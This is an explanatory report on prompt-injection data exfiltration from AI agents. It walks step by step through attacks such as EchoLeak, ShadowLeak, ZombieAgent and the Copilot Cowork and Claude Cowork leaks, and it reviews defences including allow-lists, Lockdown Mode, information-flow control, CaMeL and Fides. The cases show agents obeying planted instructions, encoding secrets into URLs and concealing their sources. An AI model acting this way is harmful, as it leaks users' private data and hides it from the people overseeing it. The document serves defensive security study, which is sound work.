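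A test covers only the attacks that its designers thought of. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes an outside firm's test of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. He set up a website so that the agent's attempts to get round an error led it to run his file. The website gave the model no harmful instruction, so the model's training to ignore planted instructions did not apply.

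*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Totals such as the 272,000 attacks in a Gray Swan competition therefore call for caution, since they may include many near-copies. Still, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against all 13 models in that competition.

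The law firm is safer with Opus 5 than with a model from 2025, and much safer than with a weak open model. But its data is at risk every time the trigger works, so it still needs to know which channels the agent could use to send data out.

### Routes out

Web requests are the most flexible route. A web address can carry extra text after the page name, which sites normally use for things like search terms. When an agent fetches an address, it sends that text to the site, whose owner can read it in a log regardless of what page comes back.

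An agent can leak data through web requests even when it isn't allowed to make up the addresses. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes a July 2026 attack on the Claude chat application, whose fetch tool refused addresses the model had made up but followed links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site that got the model to spell out private details through the links it followed, revealing the user's name, home city and employer. Under the stricter definition, this is a covert channel over a permitted tool. Anthropic closed it by no longer letting the tool follow links found in fetched pages.

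An agent can leak data through images even if it has no tool for fetching web pages. Many chat windows display images that the model links to in its answer. The user's browser loads these images automatically, which sends any data in an image's address to the server that hosts it. Developers limit this with a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load material for a page. These lists are easy to get wrong. Willison reports that the mail application Superhuman allowed images from Google's document domain, where a Google Form will store data sent in an image request. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data.

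Messaging apps can leak data when they preview links. Slack and Telegram can generate a preview by contacting the linked site as soon as a message arrives. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw was exposed in this way under its default Telegram settings. If an injected instruction led the agent to put private data in a link, the preview request sent that data to the linked site before the user had read the message. Without previews, the user would have had to click the link. Turning previews off fixes this, but the setting is in the connection to Telegram, where someone securing the agent might not think to look.

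Email is the simplest route and can carry whole documents. It also meets two of Willison's conditions, since anyone can write to the inbox and the assistant can write back. He imagines an email asking an assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages and then delete them, which would remove some of the evidence.

Data can leave a shared drive when the agent creates a link that outsiders can open or uploads a file to somebody else's account. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated such an upload in January 2026 against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The agent could contact only a short list of domains, which included Anthropic's own. An injected instruction supplied the attacker's Anthropic account key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The domain restriction did not prevent this because a rule that names only domains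 cannot distinguish one customer's storage from another's.

Code and package hosts are built for publishing. Willison cites a flaw involving GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues that anyone can file, read private projects and create pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). A planted issue could cause the agent to copy private material into a public pull request. Similarly, an agent with permission to publish a software package can publish whatever the package contains. Matsuoka lists agents publishing packages among the incidents that have already happened.

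### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) combined several of these routes. Its target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal sites and Teams chats and adding what it finds to the model's context. Only people inside the organisation could use Copilot.

The research group Aim Labs, now part of Cato Networks, found that a single external email was enough to extract data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

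1. The researchers sent an employee an email with instructions in it. Microsoft had classifiers to keep injected instructions away from the model, but the email addressed the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifiers let it through.
2. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot something. Copilot retrieved passages related to the question, so the researchers had written a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as induction and leave, to make a match likely.
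3. With the email in its context, the model followed the instruction to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address.
4. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers used it for an image, which the browser would load without a click.
5. Microsoft's page let the browser load images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and the service passed the data on to the researchers' server.
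6. The email also told its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot did not mention it as a source.

For the attack to work, the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot had permission to read the data, and one of Microsoft's own services made the request that sent the data out. Reddy and Gujral stress in *EchoLeak* that the attacker needed no login. In Matsuoka's terms, the data could get out only because three components, each harmless alone, would pass an address along.

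Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He argues that defenders should look for this pattern because the email read like ordinary instructions to a colleague, so a filter has little chance of recognising it. Aim had a commercial interest in this argument because it sold a product for detecting such violations, but the classifier's failure supports his view.

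Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore an example of what a skilled team could do to a widely used product, rather than of an actual theft.

### Copilot Cowork

A year later, PromptArmor got data out of a newer Microsoft agent without breaking any filter. The agent, Copilot Cowork, carries out office tasks across Microsoft 365 with its user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asked permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison's catalogue lists in May 2026, found that it sent messages to the user's own inbox or Teams account without asking, and that users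 had no setting to change this.

The exception for messages to the user left a way to leak data, because those messages could contain images from outside sites. The user's mail or Teams application requested the images when the user opened the message. Cowork could also obtain pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone with the link download the file without signing in, so leaking a short link was enough to expose the whole file.

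In the demonstration, the user uploaded a skill from the internet. Five of its 81 lines were the injection. The user then asked Cowork to review the week's work, which activated the skill. The injected lines described a supposed service for previewing documents. Cowork fetched a download link for each file, put the links in image addresses, and sent the user a Teams message containing the images. When the user opened Teams, the links went to the attacker's server, so the attacker could download files containing financial and personal information. The user could expand the record of the completed task to see which actions Cowork had taken, but not the content of the message.

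The attack worked in all five trials. At first, Microsoft's automatic setting chose between Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7 directly, the same injection worked and the agent exposed more, including every document used in that week's Cowork sessions, because the more capable model searched more thoroughly. Five trials are too few to give a reliable success rate, and Opus 5 might do better, but the result suggests that a more capable model is not always safer.

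This attack required more action from the victim than EchoLeak did, because the victim had to install a skill and then open a message. Installing skills is routine, though, and Cowork loaded them automatically from a folder in the user's OneDrive, where administrators had limited oversight. PromptArmor also warned about scheduled tasks. A weekly review is a natural task to automate, and an injected one would send out new files every week with nobody watching.

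PromptArmor published the finding as a design risk rather than a specific bug. It suggested reducing what each user can reach and blocking downloads from sensitive sites. Blocking downloads is a major restriction, because people can then open those files only in a browser and cannot print them or use them in Word or Excel. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw that let an attacker run commands inside the agent's sandbox and take out data despite its network restrictions. That was an ordinary security hole, which a vendor can close without changing what the agent may do, whereas the Teams message used only functions that Microsoft had provided on purpose.

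### The Silent Egress experiment

EchoLeak and Copilot Cowork show that these attacks are possible. *Silent Egress*, by four researchers at eBay, measured how often one such attack works under fixed conditions. Its agent automatically fetched any page the user mentioned and put its title, description and text into the context. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The researchers planted instructions for the agent to send a secret from its context to a server they controlled. They put these instructions in one of four places on the page, such as the title or the body. The model was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

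The researchers tested every combination of the four places, two ways of delivering the page and two ways of sending the secret, with 30 runs each. At least one request reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1% (the abstract gives about 0.89). No request reached it in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's visible answer was an innocent summary, so a safety check that reads only the answer would have missed nearly all of them.

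In half of the runs, the instructions told the agent to send the secret whole. In the other half, they told it to split the secret into four pieces and send each in its own request, so that a filter looking for a complete key would find none. Splitting reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data from 96.7% to 26.3%, but it also made the attack less reliable. Summed across the combinations, the agent made a request in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when told to split it. The small model often lost track of the longer procedure.

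These figures don't show how often splitting would have succeeded, because the results tables leave out the completion rate, which the researchers define as the share of runs in which every piece arrived. Some of the 73% fall also comes from runs in which the agent sent nothing. The measure for the first three requests is lower than the measure for the first request alone (15.8% against 26.3%), which is impossible if both follow the published definition. The safe conclusion is that checking requests one at a time can miss a secret sent in pieces.

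The researchers then tested several defences, with 30 runs for each, against the simplest attack, in which the page's body contained the instructions and the agent sent the secret whole.

| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Rule in the system prompt against obeying web content | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
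| List of permitted domains | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 0% |
| Check for random-looking text | 0% |

Telling the model to be careful reduced leaks somewhat, while no data got out when network controls were on. That difference is believable because blocking a connection doesn't depend on what the model decides. The zero for each individual control is less reliable. The address filter blocked paths containing words such as "collect", which the study's own attack addresses used and a real attacker would avoid. The check for random-looking text ignored values of ten characters or fewer, so it would have missed data split into four-character pieces, and the researchers didn't test any of the defences against splitting. The agent also attempted fewer requests with the two content filters on, and none with the check for random text. A filter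 on outgoing traffic shouldn't change what the model tries to send, so those two tests need repeating before anyone relies on them.

The list of permitted domains blocked a server that was not on it, but the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Cowork both sent data out through permitted domains.

The 88.1% is a poor guide to the risk from current agents. The conditions favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the context and the system prompt described little beyond the format for tool calls. Unlike Cowork, which searched for the week's documents, the model didn't have to find anything, so the experiment measures only the last stage of a theft. The researchers suggest that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Opus 4.7's thorough search supports this somewhat, but the low rates for Opus 5 and Gemini 4 count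 against it as a general rule. The 95% may be a better guide. An agent that completes the user's task and sends data out along the way has no reason to mention the extra request, whatever its size, though the study tested only one model and one task.

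## Limiting the addresses an agent can contact

An allow-list names the domains that an agent's tools may contact, and the software around the model blocks all others. In the *Silent Egress* experiment, an allow-list stopped every leak because the researchers' server was not on it. But data can still leak through a site that was approved because of who runs it, since almost anyone can read what arrives at many reputable sites.

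### Leaks through trusted domains

By default, the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity could visit only domains on an allow-list, but Willison noted in November 2025 that the list included webhook.site, a service that gives anyone an address and logs requests sent to it. PromptArmor had demonstrated an attack that sent a developer's Amazon cloud keys there.

A trusted site may also accept uploads to somebody else's account, as in the attack on Claude Cowork in the previous section. Rehberger had already sent data to his own account this way in October 2025, from the sandbox where the Claude chat application runs code. According to *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the sandbox's default list consisted mostly of sites that distribute software packages, and his route allowed up to 30 megabytes per file. He reported the flaw on 25 October and was told within an hour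 that it was out of scope. Five days later Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope. It had not fixed this one by January 2026, when PromptArmor used it against Claude Cowork two days after the product's release. That attack needed no human approval. It worked on Claude Haiku, a small model, and a variant worked on Opus 4.5, which resists injection better.

Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A credential broker could enforce this by removing any key the agent's code supplies and attaching the user's own. The operator would need a similar rule for every allowed service that has customer accounts.

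Redirects can also defeat these limits. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a check that looks only at the first domain can approve a request that ends at an attacker's server. Checking every address in the chain would catch this, but it would not have caught EchoLeak, where a Microsoft service on an approved domain fetched the attacker's address without the request passing through the browser.

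The wording of the list matters too. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool developers can give to Claude, an entry for a domain covers its subdomains, but an entry can be limited to one section of a site. Anthropic warns that a domain spelled with lookalike letters from another alphabet can get past a filter. A few narrow entries for courts and legislation could be enough for the law firm, but not for a general research assistant.

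### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Attacks in 2025 led OpenAI to restrict which web addresses ChatGPT could open. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode reads sources and writes a report, and users can connect it to Gmail. In *ShadowLeak*, Radware researchers sent a test mailbox an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a report on the day's mail, the agent found an employee's name and home address in another message and opened a web address that contained them.

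OpenAI's servers made that request, whereas in EchoLeak the victim's browser did, so the user saw nothing and a company firewall would have had no traffic to inspect. Radware noted that ChatGPT restricted the sites from which images in an answer could load, but found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open.

The agent refused direct requests to send the data, and it searched for suspicious addresses instead of opening them. Once the researchers persuaded it to open their address, it often left out the personal details. They then told the agent to encode the details first, as a supposed security measure, and the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. Radware's explanation is that the software handling the request received only a harmless-looking string. A filter that searched outgoing addresses for names would have missed the encoded details for the same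 reason.

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Under OpenAI's new rule, ChatGPT could open a URL only exactly as it had received it, even when told to add something. An attacker who doesn't know an employee's home address can't put it in a link beforehand, so the rule blocks the attack.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows how the same team got round OpenAI's rule without altering any address. Their email supplied 37 complete addresses on their own server, one for each letter and digit and one for the space. The agent opened them in the order that spelled out the data, and the server's log recorded the sequence. Every request complied with the rule because only the agent's choice of address carried information. The attacker controlled that choice, so this is a covert channel in the strict sense.

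The researchers also found a way to make the leak permanent. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could use its memory first and the service afterwards. A malicious file could therefore plant an instruction in memory to read a particular email before answering anything, and ChatGPT would follow that email's instructions in every later conversation. Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December.

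### Loading only addresses that are already public

In January 2026, OpenAI published a rule based on whether an exact address is already public, regardless of the reputation of the site. It works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses, builds an index much as a search engine would. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
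2. When an agent is about to load a page or image automatically, ChatGPT looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it without asking the user.
4. If it is not, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. It also displays the address, which the user can then copy or open.

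Suppose an injected instruction tells the law firm's assistant to open an address ending in Ms Adeyemi's lowest settlement figure. The crawler could have recorded that address only if someone had already published it, and it would have done so without any information about her case. Finding the address in the crawler's records therefore doesn't reveal whether the figure is right. However, an attacker who has published many such addresses, each ending in a different figure, could learn the right one by seeing which address the agent opens.

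OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain false information or injected instructions.

Rehberger points out that an agent restricted to indexed addresses can still leak data through its choice of which ones to visit. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he writes that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could build up a vocabulary of thousands. He described this trick in 2023 and notes that OpenAI's technical paper also acknowledges it. He also understands that ChatGPT treats any address the user types as safe for the rest of the chat.

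Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or use it. He first reported leaks through automatically loaded images in early 2023. OpenAI added a partial defence that December, but he later found ways past it and found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. By his account, OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. Radware's attack still worked in September, which suggests that the check did not yet cover the browsing tool Radware used, although neither source confirms this. Rehberger still considers the rule a significant improvement.

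### Links inside pages Claude has fetched

Anthropic's fetch tool had a similar rule, but Ayush Paul's attack, described in the previous section, got round it by using links in pages that Claude had already fetched. The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would not have seen them (Willison, 2026).

Paul's site could generate a new page of links after every choice, so no address had to be reused or published beforehand. OpenAI's index would have blocked most of this, since a crawler is unlikely to have recorded pages that the site creates as the agent browses. Anthropic's simpler fix stopped the tool from following such links. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and paid Paul no reward.

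This restriction makes research harder, because people doing research constantly follow links from one page to the next. Claude can still open addresses that a search returns, so someone who gets many pages into those results could learn information from which one the agent opens.

According to Anthropic's documentation from the time of Opus 4.6, the tool accepts any address that appears in a user message or in the results of the developer's own tools. Willison pointed out in 2025 that many applications paste outside text into user messages. If the law firm's harness pasted incoming mail this way, the tool would accept a stranger's link as if the lawyer had supplied it.

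### How much information a choice of address can carry

Suppose an observer sees which of *N* permitted addresses an agent fetches, and learns nothing else. Let *S* be the secret and *Y* the address that the observer sees. The information that *Y* gives about *S* is the amount by which seeing *Y* reduces the observer's uncertainty. It cannot exceed the uncertainty in *Y* itself, which is greatest when all *N* addresses are equally likely:

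*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *H*(*Y*) ≤ log₂ *N*.

Here *I* is the information shared between the secret and the observation, and *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A sequence of *k* fetches can therefore carry at most *k* log₂ *N* bits.

With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, each fetch carries at most log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits. A random six-digit code, such as a login code sent by text message, has a million possible values, or log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. The attacker needs at least four fetches to send any such code, since three carry at most 15.6 bits. ZombieAgent would use six, one for each digit.

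| Addresses to choose from | Bits per fetch, at most | Fetches for a six-digit code | Fetches for a random 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 128 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 7 |

These are minimum numbers of fetches, and a real agent may do worse, as the small model in the *Silent Egress* experiment did when it had to split a secret. But the formula leaves out the timing of the fetches, which can carry extra information if the observer records it.

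Even so, the rules on addresses greatly reduced how much data an agent could send per request. An agent that can write 200 characters of its own into an address, using the same set of 37 characters, can send about 1,040 bits in one request. Limiting it to a choice among 37 fixed addresses cuts that by a factor of 200. Copying a ten-page settlement draft character by character would take many thousands of fetches, which would be slow and easy to notice.

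Short secrets are much harder to protect. For example, whether Ms Adeyemi would settle out of court is a single bit, and one fetch can reveal it.

### Caps, caches and repeat visits

A cap on fetches limits *k*. Anthropic's tool lets developers set one, though its documentation lists no default. With a cap of ten, an attacker would need more than 7,000 addresses to extract a whole 128-bit key, but 37 would be more than enough for a login code. With a cap of three, those 37 addresses would still narrow the code from a million possibilities to about 20, few enough to try by hand if the login page allows that many attempts. The cap also has to hold across conversations, because an instruction planted in memory can make the agent send another piece of the secret each time.

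If the tool caches each page and answers repeat requests from its copy, the site's owner can't see that the agent asked again. Rehberger suggests caching pages for a few minutes, or forbidding an agent to visit the same address twice in a session. If an attacker had the agent spell out the name "Adeyemi" by visiting one address per letter, the second "e" would then be lost, but the attacker would probably still recognise the name from "adeymi".

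Banning repeat fetches helps mainly by limiting how much data can leak over a whole session. Without repeats, 37 addresses can carry at most about 145 bits if the attacker can see the order of the fetches, and 37 bits if not, however long the agent runs. A six-digit code can still leak in four fetches if the order is visible, because four different addresses allow 37 × 36 × 35 × 34 = 1,585,080 sequences. If requests arrive out of order, as Rehberger says they can, only the set of addresses counts, and the attacker needs six fetches.

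That ceiling rises with the number of addresses. Radware's researchers kept characters in order by giving each position in the text its own set of addresses, so no address had to be used twice. A ban on repeated addresses alone would therefore not have stopped them. The ban works better combined with OpenAI's index, because every extra address must then already be public.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

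If the agent never contacts a live site, the site's owner can't observe the agent's choices. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode takes this approach by limiting web browsing to cached pages. OpenAI began offering it to personal and small business accounts in June 2026.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes what users give up in this mode. Deep Research and agent mode are off, ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, and users cannot give network access to code it has written. Answers may not show images. Search results may be out of date, which matters to a law firm if a court has moved a hearing that morning. OpenAI says the mode is not meant for everyone.

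Lockdown Mode aims only to prevent data from leaving. Injected instructions can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. Willison (2026) approves of this approach because the limits are fixed rules that don't rely on the judgement of an AI system, which an attacker might deceive. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI doesn't claim that they do, and it warns that some risk remains even in Lockdown Mode, through enabled apps or undiscovered techniques.

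The setting does not change network access for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users on personal and small business accounts can also turn the setting off for a single chat. This helps when they need a live web page, but the same chat may contain sensitive material, such as the file of a lawyer's client.

### Sandboxes with no network

An operator can instead run the agent's code in a sandbox with no outside connection. This would have stopped the uploads to Rehberger's account, but the code could no longer install software packages, which is why Anthropic's default setting allowed some domains. A firm whose assistant uses the same few programs every day can install them in advance and lose little.

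A sandbox's network controls apply only to what runs inside it. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, warns that web search and web fetching in Cowork bypass these controls. An administrator who blocks the sandbox's traffic may therefore think the agent is offline when it can still open web pages. The alliance recommends turning web search off unless the work needs it and limiting browsing to a short list of sites.

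### Asking the user first

Having a person approve or refuse each action the agent proposes seems to allow live access without the risk.

The harness has to enforce user confirmation, because if the model decides when to ask, an attacker who controls the model can stop it from asking. Willison's catalogue includes an attack on the Fellou browser in which a hostile page told the agent never to ask its user for confirmation.

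Users can also judge only what they see on the screen. OpenAI's warning displays the address, so a user might notice a client's name in it. In an attack like ZombieAgent, each address ends in a single letter, and a user who approved several of them would have no reason to suspect that the letters spelled a message. Anthropic advised early Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor quoted Willison's objection that it is unfair to ask this of non-programmers.

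The remaining problem is approval fatigue: people tend to stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. OpenAI rejects strict lists of sites partly because frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking. It offers no measurements, so this is a designer's judgement, though a plausible one. If a lawyer approves 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, she would meet a malicious request about once in 200 working days, after thousands of harmless ones, and it would probably look much like the rest.

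Confirmation is therefore most useful for rare actions with serious consequences. A lawyer who has to approve every page her AI agent opens will soon stop reading the requests, but she may well read them if the agent asks only before sending a document outside the firm.

### Which controls cover mail and shared drives

Most of these measures concern web requests. The public-address rule, fetch caps and caching do not apply to email, which is sent to a recipient instead of a web address.

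| Control | Mail | Shared drives |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted web domains | Not covered | Blocks unlisted services, but not another customer's account on a listed one |
| Public-address rule, fetch caps, caching | Not covered | Not covered |
| Lockdown Mode, personal and small business accounts | Blocks live access and sending where they conflict with its protections | Blocks live access and changes on the same condition |
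| Lockdown Mode, managed workspaces | Depends on the administrator | Depends on the administrator |
| Sandbox with no network | Not covered if the mail tool runs outside it | Not covered if the drive's connector runs outside it |
| Human confirmation | Covered if the user sees the recipient and the full content | Covered if the user sees the file and who can open it |

Lockdown Mode works differently in personal and small business accounts than in workspaces that an administrator manages. When the setting arrived in June, personal and small business accounts could still search data that ChatGPT had copied from a connected service in advance, because such a search sends no live request, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026). In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically switch off connected apps, so a firm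 could turn it on for every lawyer and still have an assistant that can send email.

OpenAI advises administrators to judge each action by who can see its effects. It recommends against enabling actions whose results a malicious person might see, even in trusted apps, and rates changes visible only to trusted people as a medium risk. By this test, saving a note to a folder that only the case team can open may be acceptable, but sending mail to outside addresses is not. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of sending data out, but it can bring confidential material into the agent's context, which could then leak through another tool.

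As a middle course for mail, the firm could replace the general tool with one that sends a fixed reminder to the client's address on file and lets the model choose only the date and time of the hearing. With 365 dates and 20 half-hour slots there are 7,300 possible messages, so by the log₂ *N* bound each carries at most about 12.8 bits, and only to Ms Adeyemi. The lawyer would have to send settlement offers herself.

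## Labelling data and tracking where it may flow

A mail tool that sends only a fixed reminder protects Ms Adeyemi's settlement figure because the figure can't be added to the message. But most of the assistant's mail needs free text, and checking recipients against an approved list doesn't reveal whether that text came from her file. Information-flow control tracks where the text came from. The harness labels data when it arrives, passes the labels on to everything made from that data, and checks them against the recipient before anything leaves.

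### Labels for secrecy and trust

The method began with rules that David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out in 1973 for US Department of Defense computers that held documents at several levels of classification. Nobody may read a document above their own clearance or write to one below it. The second rule stops a person cleared for secret material from copying a paragraph of it into a public file.

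Dorothy Denning generalised the idea in 1976. Her model works with any set of labels that has an order, which determines where data may flow, and a way to combine two labels. The combined label is the least restrictive one that is at least as strict as both, and anything made from two pieces of data takes their combined label. Mathematicians call such an ordered set a lattice.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents at Microsoft. A secrecy label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have tampered with it. If *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data, two labels combine as

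(*R*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*R*₂, *t*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂)).

Only people who may read both sources may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both sources are. Before each tool call, the harness can then make two checks:

- **Trust:** a call with real consequences, such as sending mail, may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it.
- **Secrecy:** a call that sends data out may run only if everyone who will receive the data is among its permitted readers.

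Costa and colleagues point out that the secrecy check does not prevent prompt injection but limits the damage, because a deceived agent still cannot send data to anyone unauthorised to read it. With the trust check alone, an agent could still send data to an unauthorised reader, but Costa and colleagues presume this would be intentional because the decision would have come from trusted material.

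### An email based on a client file and a web page

Suppose the lawyer asks the assistant to find the new hearing date on the court's public website, then email Ms Adeyemi the date and a note on her settlement position. The firm treats the lawyer's request as trusted and readable by anyone. The web page is also readable by anyone, but untrusted because the firm doesn't control it. Ms Adeyemi's file is trusted, and only she and the lawyer may read it.

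In the simplest design, all tool output goes into the context, which carries the combined label. The table shows the decision at each call, including two calls that a planted instruction might request.

| Tool call | Label of the context before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the court's page | Trusted, anyone may read | Allowed |
| Read Ms Adeyemi's file | Untrusted, anyone may read | Allowed, because reading sends nothing out |
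| Email the date and note to Ms Adeyemi | Untrusted, lawyer and Ms Adeyemi may read | Refused: the web page may have influenced the decision |
| Email the same text to the opposing solicitor | Untrusted, lawyer and Ms Adeyemi may read | Refused on trust and on secrecy |
| Fetch another web page | Untrusted, lawyer and Ms Adeyemi may read | Refused: the address could carry data from the file |

The harness correctly blocks the solicitor's email, but it also blocks the one the lawyer asked for. The order of the calls matters too, since the harness would have refused to fetch the court's page if the assistant had read the file first.

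The harness can avoid the unwanted refusal by storing the web page outside the context and showing the model only a name for it, such as "page 1". The model can then ask for an email to Ms Adeyemi whose text comes from page 1 and her file, without having read the page. Only the lawyer's request determined the action and the recipient, so both are trusted. The text is untrusted, but the firm can allow untrusted text in the body of an email. Ms Adeyemi is allowed to read everything in the email, so the harness sends it. The harness would still refuse to send the same text to the solicitor.

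### Labels around a model that mixes everything

In an ordinary program, each line shows which values go into a result, so software can work out the result's label. A model's output can't be traced this way, since any word in the context may have influenced any word of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the combined label of everything in the context, which is safe but often too strict.

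A model still has to read the web page to extract the date. Willison proposed in 2023 that a harness use two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Untrusted text can still deceive the quarantined model, but with no tools, that model can only return a wrong answer.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

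CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this arrangement. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution in two and a half years, and that CaMeL finally broke the pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

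1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan as a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a date.
4. The interpreter stores each value with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
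5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

For the lawyer's request, the program would fetch the page, extract the date, read the file and email Ms Adeyemi. A sentence planted on the page cannot add a step that emails the solicitor, because the program is already complete.

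Separating the models does not protect the data that the steps use. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program searches chat messages for Bob's email address and emails him. An attacker who can post in the chat can supply a different address, and the program will follow its plan and email the attacker. Labels cover this case because they record that the address came from an untrusted source, so the policy can refuse to use it as a recipient.

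### Fides: labels in the agent loop

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. The harness hides a result from the model only if adding it would make the context's label stricter.

Sometimes the next step depends on hidden text. Suppose the lawyer asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model can have the quarantined model check the emails and answer yes or no, then read that answer. The answer carries only one bit, too little to contain an injected instruction, so the firm's policy can let it determine the next step. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the calendar tool receives them without the planning model reading them.

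Tasks like this make up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. A plan written entirely in advance can include branches for outcomes the planner foresees, but the planner can't foresee everything a stranger's email might reasonably ask for.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, and 36 attacker goals that researchers plant in the data the agent reads. When Costa and colleagues ran tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no checks, 21 against Fides without policy checks, and none against Fides with the checks on. The last figure leaves out three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successes, which the researchers excluded after inspecting them. Their reasons for such exclusions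 include that their policies allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link.

The next table gives the percentage of user tasks that each version completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
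| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Hiding untrusted text recovers some of the task completion lost to the checks, but with GPT-4o the loss is still about 34 percentage points. Some of this loss was intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the checks are meant to block. Most of the rest occurred because the model mixed up the names of hidden values or made unnecessary calls. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised Fides's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so models released since then may lose less.

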